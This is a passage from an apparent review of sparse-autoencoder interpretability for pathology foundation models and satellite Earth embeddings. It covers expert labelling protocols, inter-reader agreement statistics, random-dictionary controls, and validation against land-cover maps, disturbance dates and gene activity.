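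A known marker is arguably more useful than a new one for judging the method. PICASSO had no information about hobnail cells, yet it led the team to a sign that pathologists had found by other means. The second feature had the higher correlation but has weaker support. Its generated images mainly showed long, dark, more abnormal tumour cells, and the team also labelled it "tumor with elongated nuclei". The review's three predictors do not include elongated nuclei, so that part of the finding still needs testing in other patients. Kim and colleagues also call for validation in independent groups of patients before anyone uses these markers in care.

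## What happens when experts name the features?

Two pathologists interpreted PICASSO's features, but nobody scored their answers. Even experts can misname features, because people tend to see similarities between unrelated pictures and accept a label they have just read. A well-run labelling session makes these errors easier to detect.

### How to run a labelling session

In a labelling session, a reader looks at a panel, which is a set of images on which one feature is active. The reader decides whether the images share a single property and, if so, what to call it. Six steps guard against the most likely errors:

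1. Choose images from across the feature's activation range. A reader who sees only the most active images may choose a name that fits the outliers and little else. The images should also come from different patients, or the reader may name a quirk of one slide.
2. Mix in control panels. These look like the others, but their images come at random from the same kind of tissue. If a reader finds a single theme in many of them, that reader's verdicts on real features mean little.
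3. Hide the model's guess. A reader who sees an automatic label such as "necrosis" will tend to check whether it is plausible and may not notice a better name. The diagnosis can influence the reader in the same way.
4. Ask for free text before offering fixed choices. A list of terms pushes readers towards the nearest one, which hides any pattern that has no term. A list shown afterwards makes the answers easier to compare.
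5. Add a second reader who works alone. This shows whether a name depends on one person's habits. Both readers should record their answers before they talk, because a consensus conceals how often they disagreed at first.
6. Test the name on unseen images. Someone who has not seen the panel receives only the name and uses it to sort new images into active and inactive. This catches names that fit the panel but are too broad or too narrow for the feature.

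The last step needs enough images. Someone who labels 20 images by tossing a coin will get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for one feature, but if 10,000 features had meaningless names, about 200 would pass. The inactive images should also resemble the active ones. If they come from other organs, the name "colon gland" could pass even though the feature responds only to mucus inside the glands.

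### Measuring agreement between two readers

Two readers who call nearly every panel monosemantic will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of panels on which the readers agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each reader used each verdict as often as they actually did but assigned the verdicts to panels at random. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two readers.

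Suppose two readers judge 100 panels, with these results:

| | Reader B: monosemantic | Reader B: not monosemantic |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: monosemantic | 76 | 6 |
| Reader A: not monosemantic | 6 | 12 |

The two readers agree on 88 of the 100 panels, and each calls 82 monosemantic. By chance, both would say "monosemantic" for 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.6724 of the panels and "not monosemantic" for 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324. Chance agreement is therefore 0.7048, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.7048) ÷ (1 − 0.7048), or about 0.59. If each reader had called half the panels monosemantic, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 88 agreements would give a kappa of 0.76.

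Including control panels can make kappa misleading. Suppose the 12 panels that both readers rejected were all controls. Each reader also rejected six of the 88 real features, but they never rejected the same one. They agree on 86 per cent of the real features, but chance agreement is 87 per cent, so kappa for these features is slightly below zero. The overall kappa of 0.59 would then show only that both readers can recognise random images. Researchers should therefore calculate kappa for the real features alone.

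A hundred panels also give only a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval in the example runs from about 0.38 to 0.81. With 1,000 panels and the same proportions, it would narrow to about 0.53 to 0.66.

Pathologists' agreement on other tasks gives an idea of how well they might agree when naming features. For *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), two pathologists independently decided which of 6,356 questions about images to keep in a benchmark. They agreed on 94 per cent (kappa 0.85). In *From Classification to Cross-Modal Understanding* (2025), three experts sorted 500 patches of kidney tissue into five classes. All three chose the same class for 73 per cent of the patches (Fleiss' kappa 0.76).

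Readers agree less when the evidence is small or subtle. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), ten readers looked for cancer in 60 slides of lymph nodes. The average kappa between pairs of readers was 0.77 across the normal slides and those with large metastases, but 0.38 across the normal slides and those with small metastases. These readers knew what they were looking for and chose from a fixed set of answers. Readers who have to work out what a panel shows could easily agree less.

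### Why diagnostic classes are a poor guide

In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) tested whether pathologists find a dictionary's features coherent. They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on UNI embeddings of colorectal tissue and built an inspection tool that ranks each feature by how well its activation picks out patches from a single diagnostic class and labels it monosemantic or polysemantic. Two pathologists then judged the feature panels in a blinded study.

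The pathologists judged 82 per cent of the panels monosemantic. They gave this label to all 50 features that the tool had labelled monosemantic, but also to 32 of the 38 it had labelled polysemantic. Most of those 32 showed a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnostic classes.

The pathologists accepted 82 of the 88 panels in these two groups, or 93 per cent. The overall figure was 82 per cent, so other panels must have done worse. Twelve more panels with none accepted would give exactly that figure. Pathologists should reject control panels of unrelated images, but they might also reject real features that were hard to read. If the 12 were controls, the pathologists accepted 93 per cent of the real features and showed that they could reject a meaningless panel. If the 12 were real features, the acceptance rate was 82 per cent, and without controls the pathologists may have been accepting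 panels too readily.

Diagnostic class was a poor guide to whether a feature was coherent. A class records which disease or tissue a patch belongs to, while a feature may respond to something that many diseases share. Suppose a feature responds only to lymphocytes, and its active patches are split evenly among normal tissue, inflamed tissue and tumours. A pathologist would see one clear concept, but the feature's precision for any single class would be only about a third.

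The opposite error is also possible. A feature that responds to both mucus and a scanner fault could look pure if both occurred only in slides of one class. None of the 50 features that the tool called monosemantic failed in this way, but with a sample this small the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

The study's 88 panels represent less than 0.2 per cent of the 49,152 features in the released version of the dictionary, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*. If the panels came from near the top of the tool's ranking, the remaining features may be harder to interpret. The release omits the pathologists' responses, which other researchers would need to calculate kappa. Judging a panel coherent is also easier than naming it. Two readers can both call a panel monosemantic even if one sees lymphocytes and the other sees small, dark nuclei of any kind.

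### Reading features of blood cells

Blood cells should be easier to name than tissue, because each image shows mainly one cell and haematologists have a detailed vocabulary for them. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 41,906 images of single blood cells of 18 types. They asked a cytomorphologist, a specialist who identifies cells by their appearance, to review some of its features.

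The team sorted the features with high average activation into ten clusters and drew five at random from each, rather than choosing the clearest examples. The specialist, who had about 15 years' experience, looked at each feature's top-activating images from several datasets and judged whether the feature represented a meaningful concept. The results included "atypical lymphocytes with flower like nucleus" and "segmented neutrophil with packed erythrocytes". The team reports that the review confirmed various relevant features, but not how many of the 50 passed.

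In a further review, Dasdelen and colleagues compared patients with two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, CBFB::MYH11 and PML::RARA. For each subtype, they selected the 50 features that were most active relative to the other subtype, and experts judged whether each feature showed something specific to that disease. The experts accepted 32 of the 50 features for CBFB::MYH11, but only 10 for PML::RARA.

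Experts rejected 58 of the 100 features, even though all 100 differed between the two groups of patients. Some of the rejected features may reflect real signs of disease that haematologists don't yet recognise. Others may reflect differences between the patients or blood samples that are unrelated to the subtype. Expert review alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the experts would reject both.

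Experts gave two of the PML::RARA features the same description, "blasts and granulated blasts" (blasts are immature blood cells). The dictionary may have split one concept in two, or the features may differ in a way that the experts did not see or could not describe. Testing readers on unseen images could help distinguish these cases. If readers can sort the two features' images after studying examples, but not from the shared name alone, the name is too coarse.

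The description of another PML::RARA feature mentions sparse red blood cells, which suggests anaemia. This evidence is outside the leukaemia cell, so an expert asked to describe only that cell might have missed it. Free-text answers can include such details. However, Dasdelen and colleagues mention no control panels, and asking experts whether a feature was specific to a disease could have encouraged them to look for a link.

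### Adding context and cell counts

It can be hard to name a patch of tissue without seeing its surroundings. Zhao, Maliga and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to patches about 120 micrometres wide and mapped several features at once across whole slides (*Compositional and interpretable representation of histology using AI foundation models*). According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, experts then interpret the features to turn the maps into descriptions of the tissue.

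A map can help readers name a feature when the panel is ambiguous. For example, readers may be unable to tell whether a panel shows smooth muscle or connective tissue. If the map shows the feature as a continuous band along the bowel wall, muscle is more likely. But the location may also lead readers to name the anatomy when the feature responds to something else there, such as the thickness of the section. It is safer to write down a name from the patches before looking at the map.

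For some concepts, researchers can compare a feature with a count. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reports that individual features correlate strongly with counts of particular cell types in a patch, such as plasma cells and lymphocytes. The researchers did not find these features in a model trained on everyday photographs, so the features seem to depend on training with tissue images.

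A count tests a name over the feature's whole range of activation. If "lymphocytes" is the right name, a patch with 40 lymphocytes should usually activate the feature more than a patch with 10. However, lymphocytes and plasma cells often gather in the same inflamed tissue, so a feature for one will also correlate with the count of the other. Comparing patches with the same number of lymphocytes but different numbers of plasma cells would help separate the two. The method also works only for things someone already knows how to count. The paper concludes that the features are not completely monosemantic.

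### Tracing a failed prediction

Experts can also start from a prediction and work back to the features behind it. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pathway-Structured Privileged Distillation Framework for Deployable Computational Pathology*, did this with a model that uses a tissue slide to estimate the result of a genetic test for breast cancer risk. During training, each of the model's 50 modules learned from the activity of one group of related genes, called a pathway, and was named after that pathway. The modules therefore had names before anyone had looked at what they respond to in tissue.

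For selected correct and failed predictions, the team traced the most influential modules to the patches those modules weighted most heavily. ChatGPT 5.5 wrote a structured summary of this material. A clinical expert then reviewed the summary and the images for the accuracy of the description, support in the images, fit with the pathway, and ambiguity.

In one case that the model got right, a leading module was named after the G2M checkpoint, which controls whether a cell goes on to divide. The expert found moderate support on the first three criteria and noted some ambiguity. Guo and colleagues conclude that the tissue is compatible with this pathway, but that the images do not show that the pathway is active.

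The failed case was more informative. Several of the patches that the model weighted heavily showed background or nearly blank tissue. The team had tried to filter out background before running the model, but some evidently got through. A pathologist can see that an empty patch is no evidence of cancer risk without having a name for the module. Guo and colleagues suggest that image preparation, patch quality, or a lack of visible signs in the tissue may have caused the error. Rerunning the model without the blank patches would show whether they were responsible.

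The audit is weaker as a test of the pathway names. The expert knew each name and read a machine-written summary, so both could have influenced the verdict. Showing the expert the same patches under several pathway names, only one of them correct, would have been a stricter test.

### How long would it take?

PICASSO's atlas has about 10,000 features. If a pathologist needs two minutes for each, which is only an assumption, naming them all would take 333 hours, or more than eight full working weeks. Two pathologists who each named every feature would need 667 hours in total, or 1,667 hours at five minutes per feature. Control panels and tests on unseen images would add to this. At two minutes per feature, the full Histoscope dictionary would take two pathologists about 3,277 hours in total.

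Labelling on this scale is expensive but possible, since two pathologists did review the 6,356 benchmark questions. The usual response is still to read fewer features, and the way researchers choose them affects what they can learn:

- Average activation. About 2,936 of the 49,152 features in CytoSAE exceeded the team's threshold. Two readers could cover these in about 196 hours. A classifier that used only these features distinguished four leukaemia subtypes and healthy donors about as well as a full deep-learning model. But a feature for a rare cell could fall below the threshold.
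- Importance for one task. Wesp and colleagues recovered most of their embeddings' performance with ten features, which two readers could examine in 40 minutes. These are a sensible place to start, but the features that matter on average may not be those behind a particular error. An audit should also include features that are unusually active when the model fails.
- Random sampling. This is the only one of these methods that allows researchers to estimate what share of the whole dictionary experts can name. Most of the time goes on features that have no bearing on the task.

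Researchers can also save time by giving the second reader only a tenth of the 10,000 panels, which reduces the total from 667 hours to about 367. With 1,000 shared panels, the estimate of kappa would still be fairly precise. But the remaining names would depend on one person, so the important ones should still get a second reader.

Experts can instead label images, as when Zafeiriou and colleagues used pathologists' outlines to name their Gleason features. The amount of expert work then depends on the number of images rather than the size of the dictionary, but features can only be named after concepts that somebody thought to outline. Automatic tools can also write first drafts. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* calls manual interpretation a bottleneck and proposes that software generate hypotheses for experts to validate.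 Researchers could have the experts describe a sample of panels before seeing the drafts, so that the drafts don't influence their descriptions.

### When experts see what they know

Pathologists are trained to recognise diseases and tissues, which can be a disadvantage when a model has learned something else. Suppose a feature responds to slight blurring and is active mainly on tumours, because most of the tumour images came from one hospital's out-of-focus scanner. The panel will show tumours, and a pathologist may reasonably name the feature "tumour". A second pathologist, trained to look for the same things, is likely to agree, so kappa would be high even though the name is wrong.

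Random control panels might not expose this error. Random patches of tumour tissue also have tumour in common, so a reader who names them "tumour" is describing them correctly. Sorting unseen images into active and inactive would expose the error if the inactive images included sharp pictures of tumours, because the name "tumour" would not separate those from the blurred ones.

If readers must choose a tissue type, they will name a familiar one even when they recognise nothing. Options such as "no common pattern" and "staining or image quality" give them an alternative. It may also help to include a reader with different training, such as a technician who prepares and scans slides and would be quicker to notice blur or uneven stain.

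Such precautions should not lead researchers to dismiss every unfamiliar pattern. The tumor-adipose feature had no name when Wulczyn and colleagues found it, but other people then learned to recognise it reliably. That would be hard to explain if pathologists had only imagined what its patches had in common.

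## Can land-cover maps and gene activity stand in for names?

People could learn to recognise the tumor-adipose feature because a patch of tissue has visible structure. A satellite pixel is a single square of ground 10 metres wide, and no expert can recognise a pattern in it. Researchers can still work out what a feature responds to by comparing its activity with an independent record of the same places. For example, if a feature is active only where a crop map shows corn, they can name it "corn". The record could also be a list of fires and their dates or, for a tissue slide, the activity of genes in the same slice.

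Such a match is convincing only if the record and the embedding come from different data. Otherwise, they could agree because they share errors. The match must also be closer than a meaningless feature would achieve, and Benson and colleagues found that meaningless features can match surprisingly well.

### What a satellite embedding contains

A pixel embedding encodes more than the pixel's colour. AlphaEarth's encoder takes in a year of Sentinel-1 radar, Sentinel-2 and Landsat images of a location. The model was also trained to reconstruct other records from the embedding, including surface temperature, climate, elevation, label maps and laser measurements of vegetation. The encoder uses surrounding pixels too, so each pixel's embedding partly describes its neighbours.

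Tessera computes an embedding for each pixel from that pixel's observations over a year. Its developers trained the network to produce the same embedding from two random selections of the year's cloud-free dates. The embedding should therefore describe how the pixel changed over the year, regardless of which days were clear.

Language models can't yet judge features of such pixels. GPT-4.1 named features fairly well for Meissen and colleagues, but they showed it whole satellite images, in which fields and roads are visible. A single pixel appears as one colour, and an ordinary picture leaves out the radar signal, the infrared and the changes over the year. Benson and colleagues know of no established protocol for judging interpretations of pixel features, though they suggest vision-language models trained on satellite images could eventually help.

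They therefore collected 14 published maps of land cover, land use, soil, landforms and climate zones, and treated their classes as the truth. The maps are imperfect and sometimes contradict each other. ESA WorldCover, for example, describes 2021, while the embeddings describe 2024. It also uses data from the same Sentinel satellites as the embeddings, and AlphaEarth's training included label maps, so a match between a map and the embeddings may be less independent than it looks.

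### Three tests and a random control

Benson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 100,000 patches of land from around the world, each 640 metres wide, and tested them on about 100,000 others. Their main dictionaries had 1,024 features, of which an average of 16 were active per pixel.

The control dictionary consisted of 1,024 random directions that stayed fixed while the encoder, which chooses the directions for each pixel, was trained. Random directions are unlikely to correspond to anything on the ground. If this dictionary scores as well as a trained one on some test, a good score on that test is no evidence that the trained directions are meaningful.

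The team scored every method on three properties:

- Reconstruction: how much of the embeddings' variance the method explains with 16 active features or components.
- Spatial scale: the distance over which a feature changes.
- Alignment: how many of the 20 concept groups a feature matches, with an AUROC of at least 0.65 in either direction.

The main results for AlphaEarth were as follows. The correlation lengths for PCA and the trained dictionary are ranges over several similar methods.

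| Method | Variance explained | Median correlation length | Median groups matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 32.5% | 1,240 km | 12 |
| PCA | 69.6% | 200–270 km | 9 |
| Frozen random dictionary | 77.5% | 23 km | 0 |
| Trained Matryoshka dictionary | 97.0% | 20–33 km | 0 |

#### Reconstruction

Trained dictionaries gave clearly better reconstructions than the random one. The best trained dictionary left 2.7 per cent of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, about an eighth of what the random dictionary left. On Tessera, the best trained one left 8 per cent unexplained, compared with 47 per cent for the random dictionary.

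Part of the trained dictionaries' advantage over PCA comes from choosing different components for each pixel. When the team kept each pixel's 16 largest PCA components, instead of the same 16 everywhere, PCA explained 88 per cent of AlphaEarth's variance, closing about two-thirds of its gap with the best trained dictionary.

The number of active features also has to suit the embedding. For the 768-number embeddings of OlmoEarth, a satellite model, a dictionary explained only 65 per cent of the variance with 16 active features, but 87 per cent with about 185.

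#### Spatial scale

A feature for fields should change within a few hundred metres, while one for a climate zone should stay nearly constant over hundreds of kilometres. To measure this, Benson and colleagues took pairs of pixels a distance *h* apart and calculated the semivariance:

γ(*h*) = ½ × average of (*z* − *z*′)²

Here *z* and *z*′ are the feature's activations on the two pixels. Dividing γ(*h*) by the feature's overall variance gives a value near 0 when activations a distance *h* apart are similar, and near 1 when they are unrelated. The correlation length is the shortest distance at which this value reaches 0.63, which means the correlation between the activations has fallen to about 0.37.

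Features from the trained dictionaries varied over much shorter distances than the raw numbers did. Between 23 and 32 per cent of a typical feature's variance lay within a single 640-metre patch, compared with 9 per cent for a raw number. The random dictionary had almost the same correlation length as the trained ones, so sparsity alone can produce this result. The result therefore does not show that the trained dictionaries had found fields and roads where the raw numbers held only climate zones.

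The strongest features in the Matryoshka dictionary suggest how cutting a broad pattern into regional pieces can shorten its correlation length without revealing anything finer. Six features carried 40 per cent of the total squared activation, and their directions lay close to the leading principal components, which vary mainly between distant regions. A component can be positive in the tropics and negative in the far north, but a feature's activation can't go below zero, so each feature covers only one end. These features therefore mostly encode where a pixel is.

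#### Alignment

Of the 672 Matryoshka features that separated at least one class better than chance, 80 per cent matched no concept group, 8 per cent matched exactly one and 12 per cent matched several. That 88 per cent matched at most one group is not strong evidence that the features are monosemantic, because 89 per cent of the random dictionary's features did too. The random dictionary also had more features that matched at least one group, with 234 compared with 136 Matryoshka features.

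Features from the trained dictionary were also weaker detectors than the raw numbers. For 13 groups, the team compared the most specific matching feature with the most specific matching raw number. The features averaged an AUROC of 0.75 and the raw numbers 0.84, although each of those raw numbers typically matched eight groups. Someone who only wants a good crop map has little reason to replace the embedding with sparse features.

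At a looser threshold of 0.60, a trained dictionary did have at least one matching feature for more map classes than the random dictionary, 140 of 159 compared with 129. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be partly luck. The raw numbers covered 151 classes, more than either dictionary.

### Why sparse features rarely pass the threshold

The random dictionary's success follows from how AUROC treats a feature that is usually off. Suppose a feature is simply on or off. It is on for a share *p* of the pixels in a class and a share *q* of all other pixels. Now take one random pixel from the class and one from elsewhere. The feature ranks them correctly if it is on only for the class pixel, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *q*). If it is on for both or off for both, they tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half. Adding these up gives:

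AUROC = *p*(1 − *q*) + ½[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2

To reach 0.65, *p* must exceed *q* by at least 0.30. Real activations vary in strength, which can break some of the ties, but the feature must still be active on at least 30 per cent of the class. (A feature can also pass in reverse, by being active on at least 30 per cent of the other pixels.)

With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 1.6 per cent of pixels. Suppose cropland covers 12 per cent of the pixels and a feature of average activity is active only on cropland. It would be active on 13 per cent of cropland pixels, for an AUROC of about 0.57. The test would therefore record it as matching nothing, even though its activity always indicates cropland. A feature of average activity can pass the test only for a class that covers less than about 5 per cent of the pixels.

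The 80 per cent of features without a match may therefore include narrow but meaningful ones, such as a feature for one crop in one country, as well as meaningless ones. Precision, the share of a feature's active pixels that belong to the class, would be a fairer measure for narrow features. This measure would need its own random control, because a feature that is active only in a farming region would have high precision for cropland regardless of what it responded to.

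### Two uses that are not ready

#### Finding types of vegetation

Global maps often have a single class for forest, although ecologists distinguish many types. Features that each cover part of a class might reveal such types without labels. Benson and colleagues picked three features that were active mainly on woody vegetation and looked at the 2,000 patches where each was most active. For one feature, 80 per cent of these patches had a tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91 per cent had a subarctic or cool continental climate. The third was most active in dry savanna and shrubland.

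Climate and vegetation both change gradually across the globe, so almost any compact region will have a typical climate, and the maps are weaker evidence than they look. In a stricter test, the team divided all the forest patches among up to six features and compared the result with 50 random divisions into compact areas of the same sizes. The features' divisions did not match independent vegetation and biome maps significantly better than the random ones did (*p* = 0.14 and 0.31).

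The random dictionary also had features concentrated in the same climates. Its best three had 98 to 99 per cent of their top patches in the matching climate zones, compared with 93 to 96 per cent for the best trained features. But the trained features covered the zones more completely. The random dictionary's savanna feature, for example, covered the Sahel but missed southern Africa, South America and Australia. The random features were also active on nearly every pixel of their top patches, while the trained features varied within a patch. Field data would be needed to tell whether the trained features separate types of forest or mainly regions.

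#### Detecting unfamiliar regions

A model that estimates tree height from labels in one region may fail elsewhere. Researchers try to map its area of applicability, the places similar enough to the training data to trust its estimates. The usual method measures how far a new pixel is from the nearest training pixels in feature values. This distance can be misleadingly small when a single feature responds to unrelated kinds of land, a problem that sparse features might avoid.

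Benson and colleagues calculated the distance from a new pixel *x* to its five nearest training pixels, in both the raw embedding and the sparse features:

distance = average over the five of √[Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼ*(*xⱼ* − *tⱼ*)²]

Here *t* is a training pixel, and *wⱼ* is larger for features that matter more to the prediction. They then ran 88 tests for each target, holding out regions increasingly far from the training data. A good distance should be largest where the model's errors are largest, so they measured the rank correlation between distance and error.

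| Target and embedding | Tests in which sparse features did better | Median gain in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tree height, AlphaEarth | 77 of 88 | 0.17 |
| Tree height, Tessera | 75 of 88 | 0.21 |
| Elevation, AlphaEarth | 41 of 88 | 0.00 |
| Elevation, Tessera | 49 of 88 | 0.02 |

Sparse features seem useful for tree height, but training the dictionary helped only on Tessera, not on AlphaEarth. An untrained random sparse code gained 0.07 on Tessera, less than the trained dictionary, and 0.19 on AlphaEarth, slightly more than the trained dictionary. Benson and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that sparse features help with tree height because it depends on the type of vegetation, whereas elevation varies within every type.

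An agency that switched to the sparse method would also lose some warnings. When the team held out Europe, one sparse dictionary flagged 526 of 6,910 pixels that the raw embedding had accepted, but accepted 271 that the raw embedding had flagged. A cautious user could treat a pixel as unfamiliar if either method flags it.

Neither distance can detect a change in how the image relates to the target. If trees in a new region look the same from space but grow taller, their pixels will lie close to the training data and the model will still get their height wrong. Only measurements from the new region would reveal the error.

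### Testing features against dates

Maps of a single year make it hard to tell a feature for a crop from a feature for the region where it grows. Changes over time separate the two, because the crop changes while the region stays the same. Young and Keshav (2026) applied this idea to both Tessera and AlphaEarth in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*. They trained a separate dictionary for each region, so the features were less likely to encode where in the world a pixel was.

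#### Corn and soy

Young and Keshav first looked at an 8-by-11-kilometre (approximately) tile of Iowa farmland, where corn covered 45 per cent of the land. One feature was active on 40 per cent of the tile, and 91 per cent of those pixels were corn. These figures imply that it was active on about 81 per cent of the corn pixels and 7 per cent of the rest. The formula above then gives an AUROC of about 0.87, so a sparse feature can easily pass the 0.65 threshold when its concept is common in the area tested. The same feature might well miss the threshold if tested against cropland worldwide, most of which isn't corn.

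Farmers in the region often alternate corn with soy. On fields that switched from corn to soy between 2020 and 2021, the share of pixels where a corn feature was active fell from 82 to 5 per cent, while the share for a soy feature rose from 5 to 83 per cent. On fields that stayed with corn, both shares hardly changed. Features that tracked the place, the soil or the climate could not have produced this pattern.

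The sparse features' advantage over raw numbers was smaller across 100 tiles than in this example. The corn and soy features had median F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.92. The best raw numbers reached 0.92 and 0.90 when the team adjusted the threshold for each tile, and 0.90 and 0.87 with one fixed threshold. The main advantage of the sparse features was that they were easier to read. In the Iowa tile, one useful raw number was lowest on corn and highest on buildings, so its meaning depended on whether its value was low or high.

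#### Fires, storms and clearings

To find features for a disturbance such as fire, Young and Keshav calculated a contrast for each feature in each year:

contrast = average activation on disturbed pixels − average activation on undisturbed pixels in the same tile

They kept features whose contrast was large in the year or two when the disturbance should appear, small in every earlier year, and below half its peak from the third year onwards. For the 2021 Dixie Fire in California, 32 of 1,024 features met these criteria. The average of those 32 separated burned from unburned pixels with an AUROC of 0.914.

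The group also seems to be more stable than its members. When the team retrained the dictionary with different random seeds, individual features changed considerably, but the average direction of the selected group stayed nearly the same. A name for the whole group should therefore be more likely to still apply after retraining than a name for a single feature.

The full test covered 3,940 events, crop tiles and other units on six continents. The team used some of the events to choose features, then checked whether those features peaked in the expected year or years for the rest. They did for 85 per cent of the disturbances. Success ranged from 62 per cent for fires in south-eastern Australia to 100 per cent for landslides, while random sets of features from the same dictionaries typically scored 14 to 46 per cent. The Australian result is much less secure than the others because some random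 sets did about as well.

Three European windstorms provided a stricter test. Xavier struck in autumn 2017 and Friederike in January 2018, so the first growing season after both was in 2018. Vaia struck in October 2018, after the growing season, so its damage should show most clearly in 2019. The features peaked in the predicted year in all 6 tiles for Xavier, all 23 for Friederike and 41 of 60 for Vaia. Young and Keshav had chosen these features using only other Friederike tiles.

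Their random sets show that the selection found features linked to the events, but not that a learned dictionary was necessary. The same selection applied to a frozen random dictionary might also find features that follow fires. Other evidence ties the Dixie features to fire. Removing them from the embeddings cut the accuracy of a simple burn detector by 19 percentage points but did not affect detectors for slope direction and tree cover.

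#### What the features miss

The features responded to changes in the land but did not always distinguish their causes. In the south-eastern United States, wildfires activated them more strongly than the milder fires land managers set on purpose. Among the 40 per cent of fires with the strongest activation, about nine in ten were wildfires, compared with 57 per cent of all the fires tested. But the features for wind and bark-beetle damage were indistinguishable from those for logging, since all three remove the canopy. An agency investigating illegal logging would need other evidence to rule out a storm.

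A phenomenon can also be nearly absent from one embedding and clear in another. Small fires in the south-eastern United States, where plants grow back within a year, stood out in Tessera but barely rose above the background in AlphaEarth. The same selection found 15 fire features in Tessera and none in AlphaEarth. Corn and soy were more than twice as far apart in AlphaEarth as in Tessera. The team confirmed both differences on the raw embeddings, so the dictionaries did not cause them.

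Young and Keshav suspect the training methods are responsible. Tessera describes a single year, while AlphaEarth also draws on neighbouring times and may smooth over brief events. They can't be sure with only two products to compare. They recommend that anyone planning a monitoring system first check whether the embedding contains the phenomenon. This advice is sensible for deforestation rules, where an error about a single plot could affect its owner.

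### Embeddings made from coordinates

Some models produce an embedding from latitude and longitude alone. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to three of these location encoders, which had learned from photographs, satellite images or climate data. They found features for rainforest in the Amazon and desert in Australia. Other features combined unrelated things from one region, such as farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, or a wedding canopy and a dance scene in the Middle East.

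Such mixtures are understandable, because the model's only input is a position. A feature for "Amazon rainforest" may track the Amazon region rather than rainforest. The crop-rotation test can't distinguish the two, since the same coordinates always give the same embedding.

Betti and colleagues also tried to explain the embeddings with a list of 2,000 nouns taken from captions of satellite images. For Siberia, one encoder's top words included "tundra" along with general words unrelated to geography. The sparse features were more useful for finding faults in the data. Some of the most visually consistent ones responded to image artefacts around Greenland.

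Betti and colleagues ranked features by how alike the places that activate them look and how close together those places lie. Benson and colleagues tried both scores on their own dictionaries. The trained dictionaries scored higher on average than the random one, so the scores detect some effect of training. But on AlphaEarth, the random dictionary achieved 83 to 87 per cent of the trained dictionaries' gain over a uniform feature for visual similarity, and 69 to 81 per cent for closeness.

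### Gene activity as a reference for tissue

In pathology, the independent record can come from the same slice of tissue. Xenium locates individual RNA molecules, which are the copies that cells make of their active genes. The laboratory also stains the slice and scans it as an ordinary slide. Plasma cells, for example, use the genes MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 heavily, so a patch with many RNA copies of all three probably contains plasma cells. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* uses such records to score models without asking a pathologist to name the models' features.

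The benchmark, BioScore, covers 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, divided into 112,056 patches about 120 micrometres wide. The team defined 52 cell identities, each a type or state of cell, using marker genes that at least two published studies had reported. For each set of markers, a patch gets this score, with negative values set to zero:

score = average over the marker genes of log₂[(observed copies + ½) ÷ (expected copies + ½)]

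The expected number depends on how common the gene is and how much RNA the patch contains. Suppose a patch is expected to contain one copy of each of three markers. A patch with seven copies of each scores about 2.3. If it has seven copies of one and none of the others, the average is negative and the score is zero, so a single overactive gene isn't enough to give a patch a high score.

#### How the matching works

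For each image model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on 1.29 million patches without using any gene data. They then sorted its features into 3,000 groups with similar directions, so that models with larger dictionaries wouldn't get more chances to match. For each cell identity *s*, they chose the feature group *g* with the highest quality:

*Q* = ρ(*g*, *s*) − 3*U*

Here ρ is the correlation between the group's activation and the identity's gene score. *U* is a penalty for also correlating with other identities. Some overlap is unavoidable, because different cells often gather in the same places. If a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells, the group should have a correlation of about 0.3 with B cells even if it responds only to plasma cells. *U* therefore penalizes only the excess above 0.3.

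*U* is the root mean square of these excesses over all the other identities. Suppose there are 25 others, and the group's correlation with B cells is 0.45, an excess of 0.15, while the rest show no excess. Then *U* is 0.15 ÷ √25 = 0.03, and *Q* is 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51. Depending on the model, the 52 identities matched only 34 to 43 different groups without the penalty, compared with 46 to 51 with it.

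A model's BioScore is the average quality across five equally weighted cell groups: immune, cancer, stromal (supporting tissue), parenchymal (an organ's working tissue) and other cells. The eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and the three models trained on everyday images scored between 0.214 and 0.232. Every pathology model outscored every everyday-image model in all 25 pairings of their training seeds. The top six pathology models were within 0.017 of each other, so their order means little.

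The absolute scores are harder to interpret. The team chose the best of 3,000 groups on the same sections used to score it, which favours chance matches, and 25 of the identities were clearly present on only one section. The average gap between the two kinds of model also fell from 0.126 to 0.072 with rank correlation, which gives less weight to places where a cell identity is concentrated.

In a supervised test, the team trained a simple predictor to estimate the gene scores for 27 identities from each model's embeddings, then evaluated it on unseen sections. The models ranked in nearly the same order, which supports the original ranking. The predictions also correlated more strongly with the gene scores than the matched groups did, so the embeddings contain information about these cells that no single group captures.

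### Do specialist models have clearer features?

BioScore's results favour specialist models, but Wesp and colleagues found that the general-purpose DINOv3 had cleaner organ-level features on CT and MRI than the biomedical BiomedParse. The level of detail could explain the difference. Organs are large and have recognisable outlines, which a model might learn to use from photographs, but it may only be able to learn the differences between cells from images of tissue.

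If this is right, general models should keep up with pathology models on large, obvious structures and fall behind on small ones. The correlations between cell identities and their best-matching groups support this only in part:

| Cell identity | Pathology models, average | Everyday-image models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone-producing cells in pancreatic islets | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| One type of stem-like cancer cell | 0.54 | 0.18 |
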